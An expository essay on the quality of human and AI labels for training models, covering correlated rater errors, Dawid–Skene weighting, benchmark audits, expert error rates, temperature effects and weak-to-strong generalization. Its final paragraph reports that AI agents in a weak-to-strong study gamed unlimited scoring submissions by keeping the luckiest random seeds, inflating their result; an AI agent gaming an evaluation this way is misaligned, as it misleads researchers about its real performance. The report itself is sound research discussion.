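Combining labels from real raters can help about as much as the independent model predicts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers were each right 83% of the time and erred independently, agreement would have risen to 78%. However, this test can't detect mistakes that the raters shared with the researchers. OpenAI still usually collected only one label per comparison, so that the same labour could cover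 more comparisons.

Under a standard formula from survey sampling, the labels of *k* raters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. In the example with shared errors, *r* is 0.44, so eleven raters are worth about two votes, and no number of raters would be worth more than 2.25.

That level of correlation is realistic for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 sentence pairs from each of three datasets. The average correlation of their errors was between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset, all nine misclassified the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

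Human raters did better in the same study. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates how well they did, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human raters as the truth, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. The human figure also came from sampling the pooled labels, without following individual raters from item to item.

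### Weighting raters with the Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's accuracy and the right answers at the same time, without gold items.

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, each make the same 40 two-way choices:

| Pattern of labels | Items |
| --- | --- |
| All three agree | 20 |
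| A and B agree, C differs | 9 |
| A and C agree, B differs | 7 |
| B and C agree, A differs | 4 |

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the two answers are equally likely to be right and that each rater has a single accuracy. The method then works as follows:

1. Treat the majority's choice as correct for now. A sides with the majority on 36 of 40 items (90%), B on 33 (82.5%) and C on 31 (77.5%).
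2. Use those accuracies to work out how probable each answer is. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that A is right. The odds are about 4.7 to 1 for B and 3.4 to 1 for C. On the four items where A stands alone, B and C together have a weight of 4.7 × 3.4, or about 16, against A's 9. The majority's answer therefore has a probability of 16/(16 + 9), or about 64%.
3. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities. On the four disputed items, A now gets 36% of the credit and B and C get 64%. With the other items reweighted in the same way, the new accuracies are 89% for A, 79% for B and 73% for C.
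4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

On the four disputed items, the probability that the majority is right falls from 64% to 55%, then 51%, then 49%, which makes A's answer more likely. The estimates settle at accuracies of 94% for A, 75% for B and 70% for C, and A's answer has a 70% probability of being right on those four items. The estimates favour A because B and C agree with each other on only 24 of the 40 items, barely more than the 20 expected from random answers, while both agree with A more often. Their agreement against A is therefore weak evidence.

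The full method replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of how often they give each label for each true answer. The table can describe a rater who catches every dangerous dose but also flags many safe ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general rule for the second step: the probability that an item's true label is *k* is proportional to how common *k* is, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if *k* were true. An extension called GLAD accounts for the item's difficulty by setting a rater's chance of being right at 1/(1 + e^(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the rater's ability and *β* is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 1.5 would be right 82% of the time when *β* is 1, but only 57% when *β* is 0.2.

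The simple version needs more than two raters, because a single agreement rate, such as Anthropic's 63%, can't determine two accuracies. Some gold labels can supply the missing information. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels to set its starting values. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites work by Ipeirotis and others in which even a small amount of trusted data substantially improved estimates of raters' quality.

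The algorithm assumes that raters err independently given the true answer, and its estimates can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer because they consult the same chatbot. A agrees with each of them on 66% of items, and they agree with each other on all of them. The accuracies that best fit this pattern are 100% for B and C and 66% for A, so the algorithm would rank the best rater last and output the chatbot's answer on every item. About thirty gold items would probably reveal the problem, since A would get around 27 right and B and C around 21 each.

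Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods that assume raters vote independently can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many raters vote, even if each rater is better than chance. In the paper's construction, raters vote more or less independently when one answer is true, but tend to vote as a block when the other is true, and the block is sometimes wrong. A method that assumes independence treats the block's vote as overwhelming evidence, while one that accounts for the blocks could use the unusual unanimity as a clue to the true answer.

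Their own method estimates these links between raters, and it outperformed the standard ones on three tasks with six AI models as judges. The method may be harder to apply to people, who often label too few of the same items to show which raters tend to make the same errors. Kohli also tested Dawid–Skene on the nine AI judges, where it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

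The algorithm also treats differences in taste as errors. If most raters like long answers, it will rate someone who prefers short ones as inaccurate and give their labels less weight. The algorithm works best when questions have one right answer, several raters label each item, and there is no obvious source of shared mistakes.

### A second check by an expert or a model

An expert's time is best spent on the items where raters disagree. Suppose two raters are each 80% accurate and an expert who is always right settles their disagreements. If the raters' errors are independent, the expert reviews 32% of the items and 4% of the final labels are wrong. If half of each rater's errors fall on the same 10% of items, the expert reviews only 18% of the items, but 11% of the final labels are wrong, nearly three times as many.

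Software can also look for probable mistakes among items that raters agree on or that only one person has labelled. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021. Suppose raters have marked 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe. The developer splits the answers into five parts, trains a classifier on four and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth, then repeats this until every answer has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The developer then sets a threshold for each label by averaging the probabilities that the classifier assigned to that label across the answers raters gave it. Suppose this average is 70% for "unsafe". If a rater marked an answer safe but the classifier gives it an 85% probability of being unsafe, it is above the threshold and probably mislabelled, so a person reviews it.

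Reward models can similarly be used to check preference labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on one set of human choices. For about a quarter of those same choices, the models' average score was higher for the response the human had rejected.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in other models' answers. They trained it mostly on code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs, so they knew what a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors from the pool that had helped train ChatGPT. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than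 they did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

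The gap between 24% and 6% has at least two possible causes besides reviewers noticing real faults they would have missed. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Reviewers may also have accepted some false criticisms because they sounded convincing. Having other people review the same answers without the critiques would show how much the first cause contributed, and having an expert check the criticisms would do the same for the second. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training a model on the corrected labels improved it, and they warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases.

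CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. Some recent checks need no specially trained critic. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 test questions. Stronger models should match a correct stored answer more often than weaker ones do, so if they match it less often, the stored answer is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and judged 95% of them mislabelled. It based its decisions on the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake common to strong models could be counted as an error in the stored answer.

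Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still get the question wrong, a person examines it and makes the final decision.

All these checks can miss errors that raters share if the model doing the checking has learned from people's labels. In the earlier example, raters are 80% accurate and share half their errors. A model trained on enough of their labels could learn to predict the majority label perfectly, so it would be right on 90% of items and wrong on the 10% that all the raters get wrong. If this model checked one rater's labels, it would flag 10% of them, all of which would be wrong, but miss another 10% that are also wrong. After the flagged labels were corrected, the model and the labels would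 agree completely, and every remaining error would be systematic.

Such a model would also seem more reliable than the people it learned from, because it would agree with each rater on 90% of items, while any two raters would agree on only 82%. Real studies show the same pattern. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted 1,150 web documents into categories, and each had a higher average kappa with two language models than with the other people. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed chatbots' replies, and OpenAI's o3 model matched the average human score better than individual workers did (0.58 against 0.32 on a scale similar to kappa). The researchers also looked at disagreements between o3 and the workers, and tended to side with o3. The model may well have been more accurate than a typical worker, but its agreement with the average score can't show whether that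 score is right.

Anthropic's early work has an example of each effect. Its largest preference model was trained on crowd workers' choices, but its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, presumably because training had averaged out some of the workers' random errors. The other example is a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The preference models strongly favoured the wrong explanation.

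To find errors that raters share, someone who doesn't share them has to check labels that nobody has questioned. A project can randomly pick 200 items its raters agree on and have an expert label them from a current source, without seeing the raters' labels or a model's opinion. For two raters who are each 80% accurate, the expert should find about 12 wrong labels if the raters' errors are independent, and about 27 if half of them are shared.

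## Judging raters against the error rates of experts

A project that finds 12 wrong labels in a random sample of 200 has an error rate of about 6%. That would be poor if raters only had to look up the usual maximum dose of paracetamol, but on borderline biopsies it would be far better than most specialists manage. Before setting a target, a buyer needs to know how often qualified people make mistakes when doing their own jobs carefully. Researchers have studied this in several professions, though they have not all measured the same thing.

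### Errors and disagreements

In some fields, later events show whether an expert was right. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the half of the trial without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. They detected 73.8% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had none. The other 26.2% of cancers were diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. Some of these may have been invisible on the scan or have grown afterwards, so misreading may account for only some of the misses.

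Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints whose owners are known. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, had 169 examiners compare about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners declared a match between prints from two different people in 0.1% of the relevant comparisons, and wrongly ruled out a true match in 7.5%. They could also answer "inconclusive" or reject a print as too poor to use, and neither answer counted as an error.

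Errors in medical diagnosis are harder to establish, because somebody has to decide afterwards what the doctor should have noticed. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, combined three studies in which reviewers searched patients' records for missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis. They estimated that about 5% of American adults in outpatient care experience such an error each year. Two of the three studies concerned cancer, so the national figure is an extrapolation. The reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, which can make an early sign look more obvious than it was.

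For many biopsies, the best available standard is the opinion of other experts. CancerNetwork describes the B-Path study, led by Joann Elmore, in which 115 pathologists made 6,900 diagnoses from breast biopsy slides. Their diagnoses differed from an expert panel's about 25% of the time. They matched the panel on 96% of readings of invasive cancer but only 48% of readings of atypia, a condition in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The panel could have been wrong about some of these slides.

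Atypia is also hard to diagnose consistently. Pathologists who read the same slides twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time, and two different pathologists agreed on it 43% of the time. Much of the disagreement would remain even if the same pathologist read every slide.

Decisions in peer review and insurance underwriting can't be checked against a later correct answer, so researchers measure only how much the experts disagree. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran a large machine-learning conference in 2014, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. If every paper had one right decision, the committees' average error rate was at least 13%. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same risks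 independently. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average quote, more than five times what the company's executives had expected. If two quotes averaged $10,000, a difference of that size would put them at $7,250 and $12,750, and their combined error would be at least $5,500 whatever the right price was.

| Field | Task | What counted as an error | Denominator | Rate | Source |
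| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | Diagnosing outpatients | Missed opportunity, judged from records | US adults in outpatient care, per year | About 5% | Singh and colleagues |
| Radiology | Two radiologists screening for breast cancer | Cancer not detected at screening | Women with cancer | 26.2% | Gommers and colleagues |
| Radiology | The same | False alarm | Women without cancer | 1.5% | Gommers and colleagues |
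| Breast pathology | Diagnosing a biopsy from one slide | Difference from an expert panel | All readings in the test | About 25% | B-Path, in CancerNetwork |
| Fingerprints | Comparing two prints | Declared a false match | Usable pairs from different people | 0.1% | Ulery and colleagues |
| Fingerprints | The same | Ruled out a true match | Usable pairs from the same person | 7.5% | Ulery and colleagues |
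| Peer review | Accepting or rejecting a paper | Different decision by a second committee | Papers judged twice | 26% | Cortes and Lawrence |
| Insurance | Pricing a risk | Difference between two quotes | Average of the two quotes | 55% (median) | Kahneman and colleagues |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 26.2% for radiologists is a share of women with cancer, while the 5% for doctors in general is a share of all adult outpatients, most of whom had nothing that a doctor could have missed. The table therefore doesn't show that radiologists are about five times as error-prone as doctors in general.

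An error rate can depend heavily on its denominator. Suppose 10% of scans are abnormal, and readers miss 30% of those and raise false alarms on 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 scans, they miss 30 of the 100 abnormal ones and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 normal ones. That makes 39 errors, so their error rate is 3.9% across all scans but 30% across the abnormal ones.

The gap is wider in real screening because cancer is rarer. In the Swedish trial, 1.76 women per 1,000 in the group without AI had a cancer that screening did not detect. If these were 26.2% of all cancers, about 6.7 women per 1,000 had cancer. The radiologists also raised false alarms for roughly 15 per 1,000, so they erred on about 1.7% of women. Someone who cleared every woman without looking would have erred on only 0.7%. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

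The mix of cases changes an error rate in a similar way. About 30% of the readings in the B-Path study were of slides the panel had classed as atypia, which is much rarer in ordinary practice. When Elmore and colleagues later reweighted the results to match the mix of biopsies that American women have, the share of diagnoses that differed from the panel's fell from about 25% to about 8%, although the pathologists and their readings were the same.

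Reweighting also helps to show how far a patient can trust a diagnosis she has already received. When the panel had diagnosed atypia, pathologists gave a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. But when a pathologist in ordinary practice diagnoses atypia, the panel would give a milder diagnosis 53.6% of the time and a more serious one only 8.6% of the time, according to figures in The ASCO Post. Pathologists' errors tend to be too mild in the first comparison and too serious in the second because harmless slides are so common that even a small share of them, misread as atypia, makes up most of the atypia diagnoses.

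When dangerous doses are rare, a rater who catches nearly all of them may still be wrong about most of the answers they flag. A developer needs to check a sample of the approved answers to estimate how many dangerous ones the rater missed, and a sample of the flagged answers to estimate how many good ones the rater rejected.

### Experts who write questions for AI

Experts who write questions and answer keys for AI models do work much closer to rating. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult test questions for models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for a share of a $500,000 prize pool, and reviewers with graduate degrees checked them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) told the reviewers to spend about three to five minutes on each question and did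 not require them to solve it if that would take longer than five.

The exam's organisers, who are the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of the contributors, audited it themselves and described the results in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, and discussed each suspected error with the auditors and question writers until they all agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. They arrived at a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions. If that figure rests on the second sample alone, its margin of error is about 5 points.

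Outside auditors found more problems in some subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's stored biology and chemistry answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of them to be wrong or misleading.

The organisers replied with a peer review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that critics had proposed, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to the critics' result, when a single reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as faulty. The organisers argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases somebody knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They add that some answers come from contributors'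 own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

Their argument about single objections is sound. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of correct answers, about 14% of correct answers will receive at least one objection. But discussing each objection with the question's author can introduce the opposite bias, toward accepting wrong answers, since the author has a reason to defend the answer and may know the subject better than the reviewer. The appeal to unpublished experiments is weaker. An answer that rests on them may well be right, but someone who wants to train or test a model with it can't confirm that.

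Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's text-only physics questions that required several steps of reasoning, and found 16 whose stored answer was wrong or physically impossible. They chose the questions by format and type of reasoning, without looking for suspicious answers, so 16% is a fair estimate of the error rate for questions of that kind, give or take about 7 percentage points.

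The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), put all 2,500 questions through a process that combined outside experts, attempts by several AI models and a final decision by in-house experts. It kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the notation or the explanation that came with an answer, and the team could not settle the uncertain questions. The share of answers shown to be faulty is therefore lower than 73%, the combined share of revised and uncertain questions.

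The models' scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points across all the text-only questions and 38.04 points on those where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the total (9.95/38.04). The same calculation gives almost the same figure for four of the other six models. The 26% includes formatting repairs and leaves out any wrong answers among the uncertain questions. The higher scores do not independently prove that the new answers are right, because the team had used models' answers to help find and repair the faults.

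One of the revised questions was about a technique for speeding up a language model, in which a second model drafts words and the main model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the main model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical answer. The person who wrote the original answer knew the subject well enough to think of the rounding, so hiring someone better qualified might not have prevented the error, but specifying in the question whether to ignore the hardware would have.

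These audits probably overstate how often experts write wrong answers, because of how the organisers chose the questions. A contributor could submit a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the stored answer is wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempted submissions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If the stored answer was wrong in only 3% of the attempted submissions, and the models failed all of those, then 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, would have had wrong answers before any person reviewed them. A developer who pays experts only for questions that its current model fails creates the same problem, and should check those questions more carefully than the rest.

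### Audits that examine only suspicious items

An audit can also overstate the error rate by looking only where errors are likely. Land and Bikel searched for wrong stored answers with a statistical test that compares strong models with weak ones. The test flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. An AI judge classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or having no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

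An auditor who examined only the flagged questions would report an error rate of 81%. The expected rate across the whole collection is 6.6%, with about 708 faulty questions among the flagged and 549 among the rest. Repairing every flagged question would therefore still leave more than two-fifths of the faulty questions uncorrected.

The opposite mistake is to divide the errors found by the size of the whole set when only part of it was checked. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 entries in a set of questions about long documents, or 9.8%. He found them mainly by checking confident answers from one AI system that had been marked wrong. He states that the overall error rate remains unmeasured, since nobody has audited a random sample. The 106 errors also vary in seriousness. In 26 of them, the question was sound but the recorded answer was wrong. Others had ambiguous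 wording or an incomplete answer, and ten referred to a document that was not in the set.

Some researchers deliberately include extra suspicious items in their samples. To test their software for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, Balepur and colleagues took from each dataset up to ten questions that the software had flagged for a given type of flaw and up to ten that it had not. A random sample might have contained too few flawed questions for the test. But the share of flawed questions in a sample like this depends on how the researchers chose the questions.

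A developer can use the same approach and still estimate the overall error rate by weighting the results. Suppose software flags 5% of labels, and an expert checks 100 flagged labels and 300 unflagged ones. If the expert finds errors in 60% of the flagged sample and 2% of the unflagged sample, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%, or 4.9%.

### How far professional graders agree

Developers also hire professionals to judge finished work, which is the closest match to ordinary rating. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, compare work by AI models with work by human professionals. The graders agreed with one another about 71% of the time, close to the 72.6% agreement among the raters who labelled data for InstructGPT. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the similar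 rates suggest that long experience does not remove disagreement about which of two documents is better.

Agreement also depends on how precise the graders' judgements have to be. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six people independently marked 18 solutions to physics problems. Pairs of graders agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% on which step contained the first error. With only 18 solutions these figures are rough, but the drop is large. Developers should therefore expect far more disagreement when they pay for step-by-step marking than when they pay for a verdict on the answer, even from the same graders.

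In the pilot, the researchers also asked graders whether each solution was coherent, but dropped the question as uninformative because graders gave the same rating in 92% of cases.

### What carries over to rating

Experts at work usually have more information than a rater does. The pathologists in the B-Path study saw one slide per case. In practice, as The ASCO Post notes, they often seek a second opinion, look at more slides or use special stains, so their real accuracy may be higher. Raters work in conditions closer to those of the study, since they typically see one question and two answers and cannot ask the user anything. For example, a pharmacist would ask about someone's weight and liver before saying whether they can safely take another paracetamol, because the right answer may depend on either.

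Experts' error rates also depend on whether they work with colleagues. Pairs of radiologists achieved the 73.8% detection rate in the Swedish trial, so it is the wrong standard for a rater working alone. In the fingerprint study, a second examiner working independently would have caught every false match and most of the true matches that were wrongly excluded. Examiners could also decline to decide, while many rating forms require a choice. This may explain some of the difference between fingerprint examiners' error rates and raters'.

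Consequences affect which errors people make as well as how many. About three-quarters of the women the Swedish radiologists recalled had no cancer, which is sensible when a false alarm leads to another test and a missed cancer can be fatal. A rater who marks drug advice may never learn what happened to anyone who followed it, and has no reason to lean towards caution unless the instructions say so. The developer has to decide how many good answers it will lose for each dangerous one caught, and tell the raters.

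In other ways, rating is easier than professional work. A rater can look up the maximum dose of paracetamol, but a radiologist cannot look up whether a shadow is a tumour. A buyer should not accept a 26% miss rate on questions that can be looked up just because radiologists have one. The pathologists' results are a better guide to how expectations should vary. Pathologists disagreed with the panel on 4% of readings of invasive cancer and 52% of readings of atypia, so a single target would have been too lenient for invasive cancer or impossible for atypia. A project can likewise set a strict target for items with a clear answer and send borderline ones to several people.

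The most useful standard is how well experts do on the project's own items. A developer could have pharmacists label 200 items using the raters' form and time limit, and have other pharmacists label the same items with current references and no time limit. A separate panel would decide the correct answers. Suppose the raters are wrong on 12% of the items, the pharmacists using the same form and time limit on 10%, and the pharmacists with references and unlimited time on 3%. Replacing the raters with pharmacists would then lower the error rate by about 2 percentage points, and giving the pharmacists references and more time would lower it by another 7. A sample of 200 is large enough to detect the 7-point difference but not the 2-point one, so the developer would have good reason to improve working conditions before paying more for pharmacists.

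## What wrong demonstrations do to a model

Even careful pharmacists with good references will leave some errors in the data. Those errors reach the model most directly through demonstrations, which are answers that raters write for it to imitate. The model learns to give each answer about as often as the raters gave it. The number of mistakes that reach users then depends on whether the raters made the same mistakes as each other and on how the model chooses between the answers it has learned.

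### Why a model copies the raters' mix of answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over the dataset, where x is a question, y is the answer a rater wrote, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The penalty for each answer is close to zero when the model gives that answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

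Suppose 100 raters answer the paracetamol question, and 80 write 4 grams while 20 write 6. If the model gives "4 grams" a probability of p and "6 grams" the rest, its average penalty is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that splits its probability evenly and 0.93 for one that is 99% sure of the right answer. The minimum is 0.50, at p = 0.8, so training pushes the model towards the raters' 20% error rate and penalises it for being more certain of the right answer. With any number of possible answers, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the raters' frequencies.

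In real datasets, most questions appear only once, so the model has to combine what it learns from similar questions. A mistake that recurs across many related questions therefore affects the model more than a mistake on a single question, which has little effect unless training goes on long enough for the model to memorise it.

### How temperature changes the error rate

A model doesn't have to give answers in the proportions it learned. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written T, which changes each probability as follows:

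p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more probable answers, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the most probable one.

The effect can be either fewer errors or more. In the first case below, 80% of raters give the right answer and the other 20% are split evenly among four wrong ones. In the second, 60% give the same outdated answer and 40% give the current one.

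| Temperature | Error rate, scattered mistakes | Error rate, shared outdated answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | 84% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the first case, the squares are 0.64 for the right answer and 0.0025 for each of the four wrong ones, or 0.01 in total, so the error rate is 0.01/0.65, about 1.5%. In the second case, the squares are 0.36 for the outdated answer and 0.16 for the current one, so the model gives the outdated answer about 69% of the time.

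At low temperature, a model favors the most common answer among its raters, so it fails when too many of them share a mistake. The right answer can be the most common without a majority. If 30% of raters are right and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, a model at a temperature near 0 will always give the right one. But if 60% of the demonstrations for adding rows to a pandas table use the removed append function, a developer who lowers the temperature to make the model more reliable will get code that fails every time.

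The table assumes an idealised model that matches the raters' frequencies perfectly and picks a whole answer at once. Real models choose one word or part of a word at a time and apply the temperature at each step, so the figures for a long answer would differ.

### Models that outplay their teachers

Chess is a clean test because it has a well-established measure of skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models on transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a transcript, without being given the rules or shown a board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

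At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1 they had no such advantage, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that exactly matches the average of its teachers can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

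The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder. If other players choose differently in that position, a model that picks the most common move avoids the blunder.

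The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not varied enough, and they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in this dataset than in the other two. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000 who does so, because the mistakes that remain at 1500 are ones that many players share. This explanation fits the theory, but comparing the three models can't confirm it, because a model this small, playing without a board, may be unable to play much better than 1500 whatever games it learns from.

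Simulated teachers allow a stricter test because researchers can control exactly which facts each teacher gets wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and 100 "experts", each of whom had only 20% of the facts right. The researchers corrupted the other 80% independently for each expert, so the wrong answers were scattered. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. This method works best when errors are independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

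They also tested a second way for a model to surpass its teachers, which doesn't require the teachers' errors to be independent. If people write mostly about what they know, the common answer on each subject comes from those who understand it. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, a model could become highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the material. This gives developers another reason to let raters skip questions outside their field, since a skipped question can't add to the count of a wrong answer.

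### Strong models with weak teachers

In the chess study many teachers corrected one another's mistakes. A model may also do better than its demonstrations because pre-training has already taught it something about the subject. In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested this by letting small models teach large ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels:

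share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer. On the language tasks, an adjustment that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when student and teacher differed most in size.

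Student models also learned their teachers' mistakes as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes came from a simpler model that the student could imitate exactly, the student hardly improved on its teacher. In an extreme version, they added the teacher's verdict to each question, as in "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" This made the teacher trivial to copy, and the share of the gap recovered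 fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

A buyer therefore can't judge from the error rate alone how much harm a set of labels will do. The harm also depends on how easily the model can predict the mistakes, and many of the mistakes raters share follow simple rules, such as never mentioning that cold remedies contain paracetamol. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than the mistakes of the small models they used, because a model trained on human writing has seen a great deal of human reasoning.

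Later work has improved on these results, though mostly on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two Anthropic researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a set of preferences between chatbot answers, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and found a method that recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this, for instance by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best, so the 97% may be somewhat inflated. The winning method also worked on separate mathematics and programming data. When the team tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

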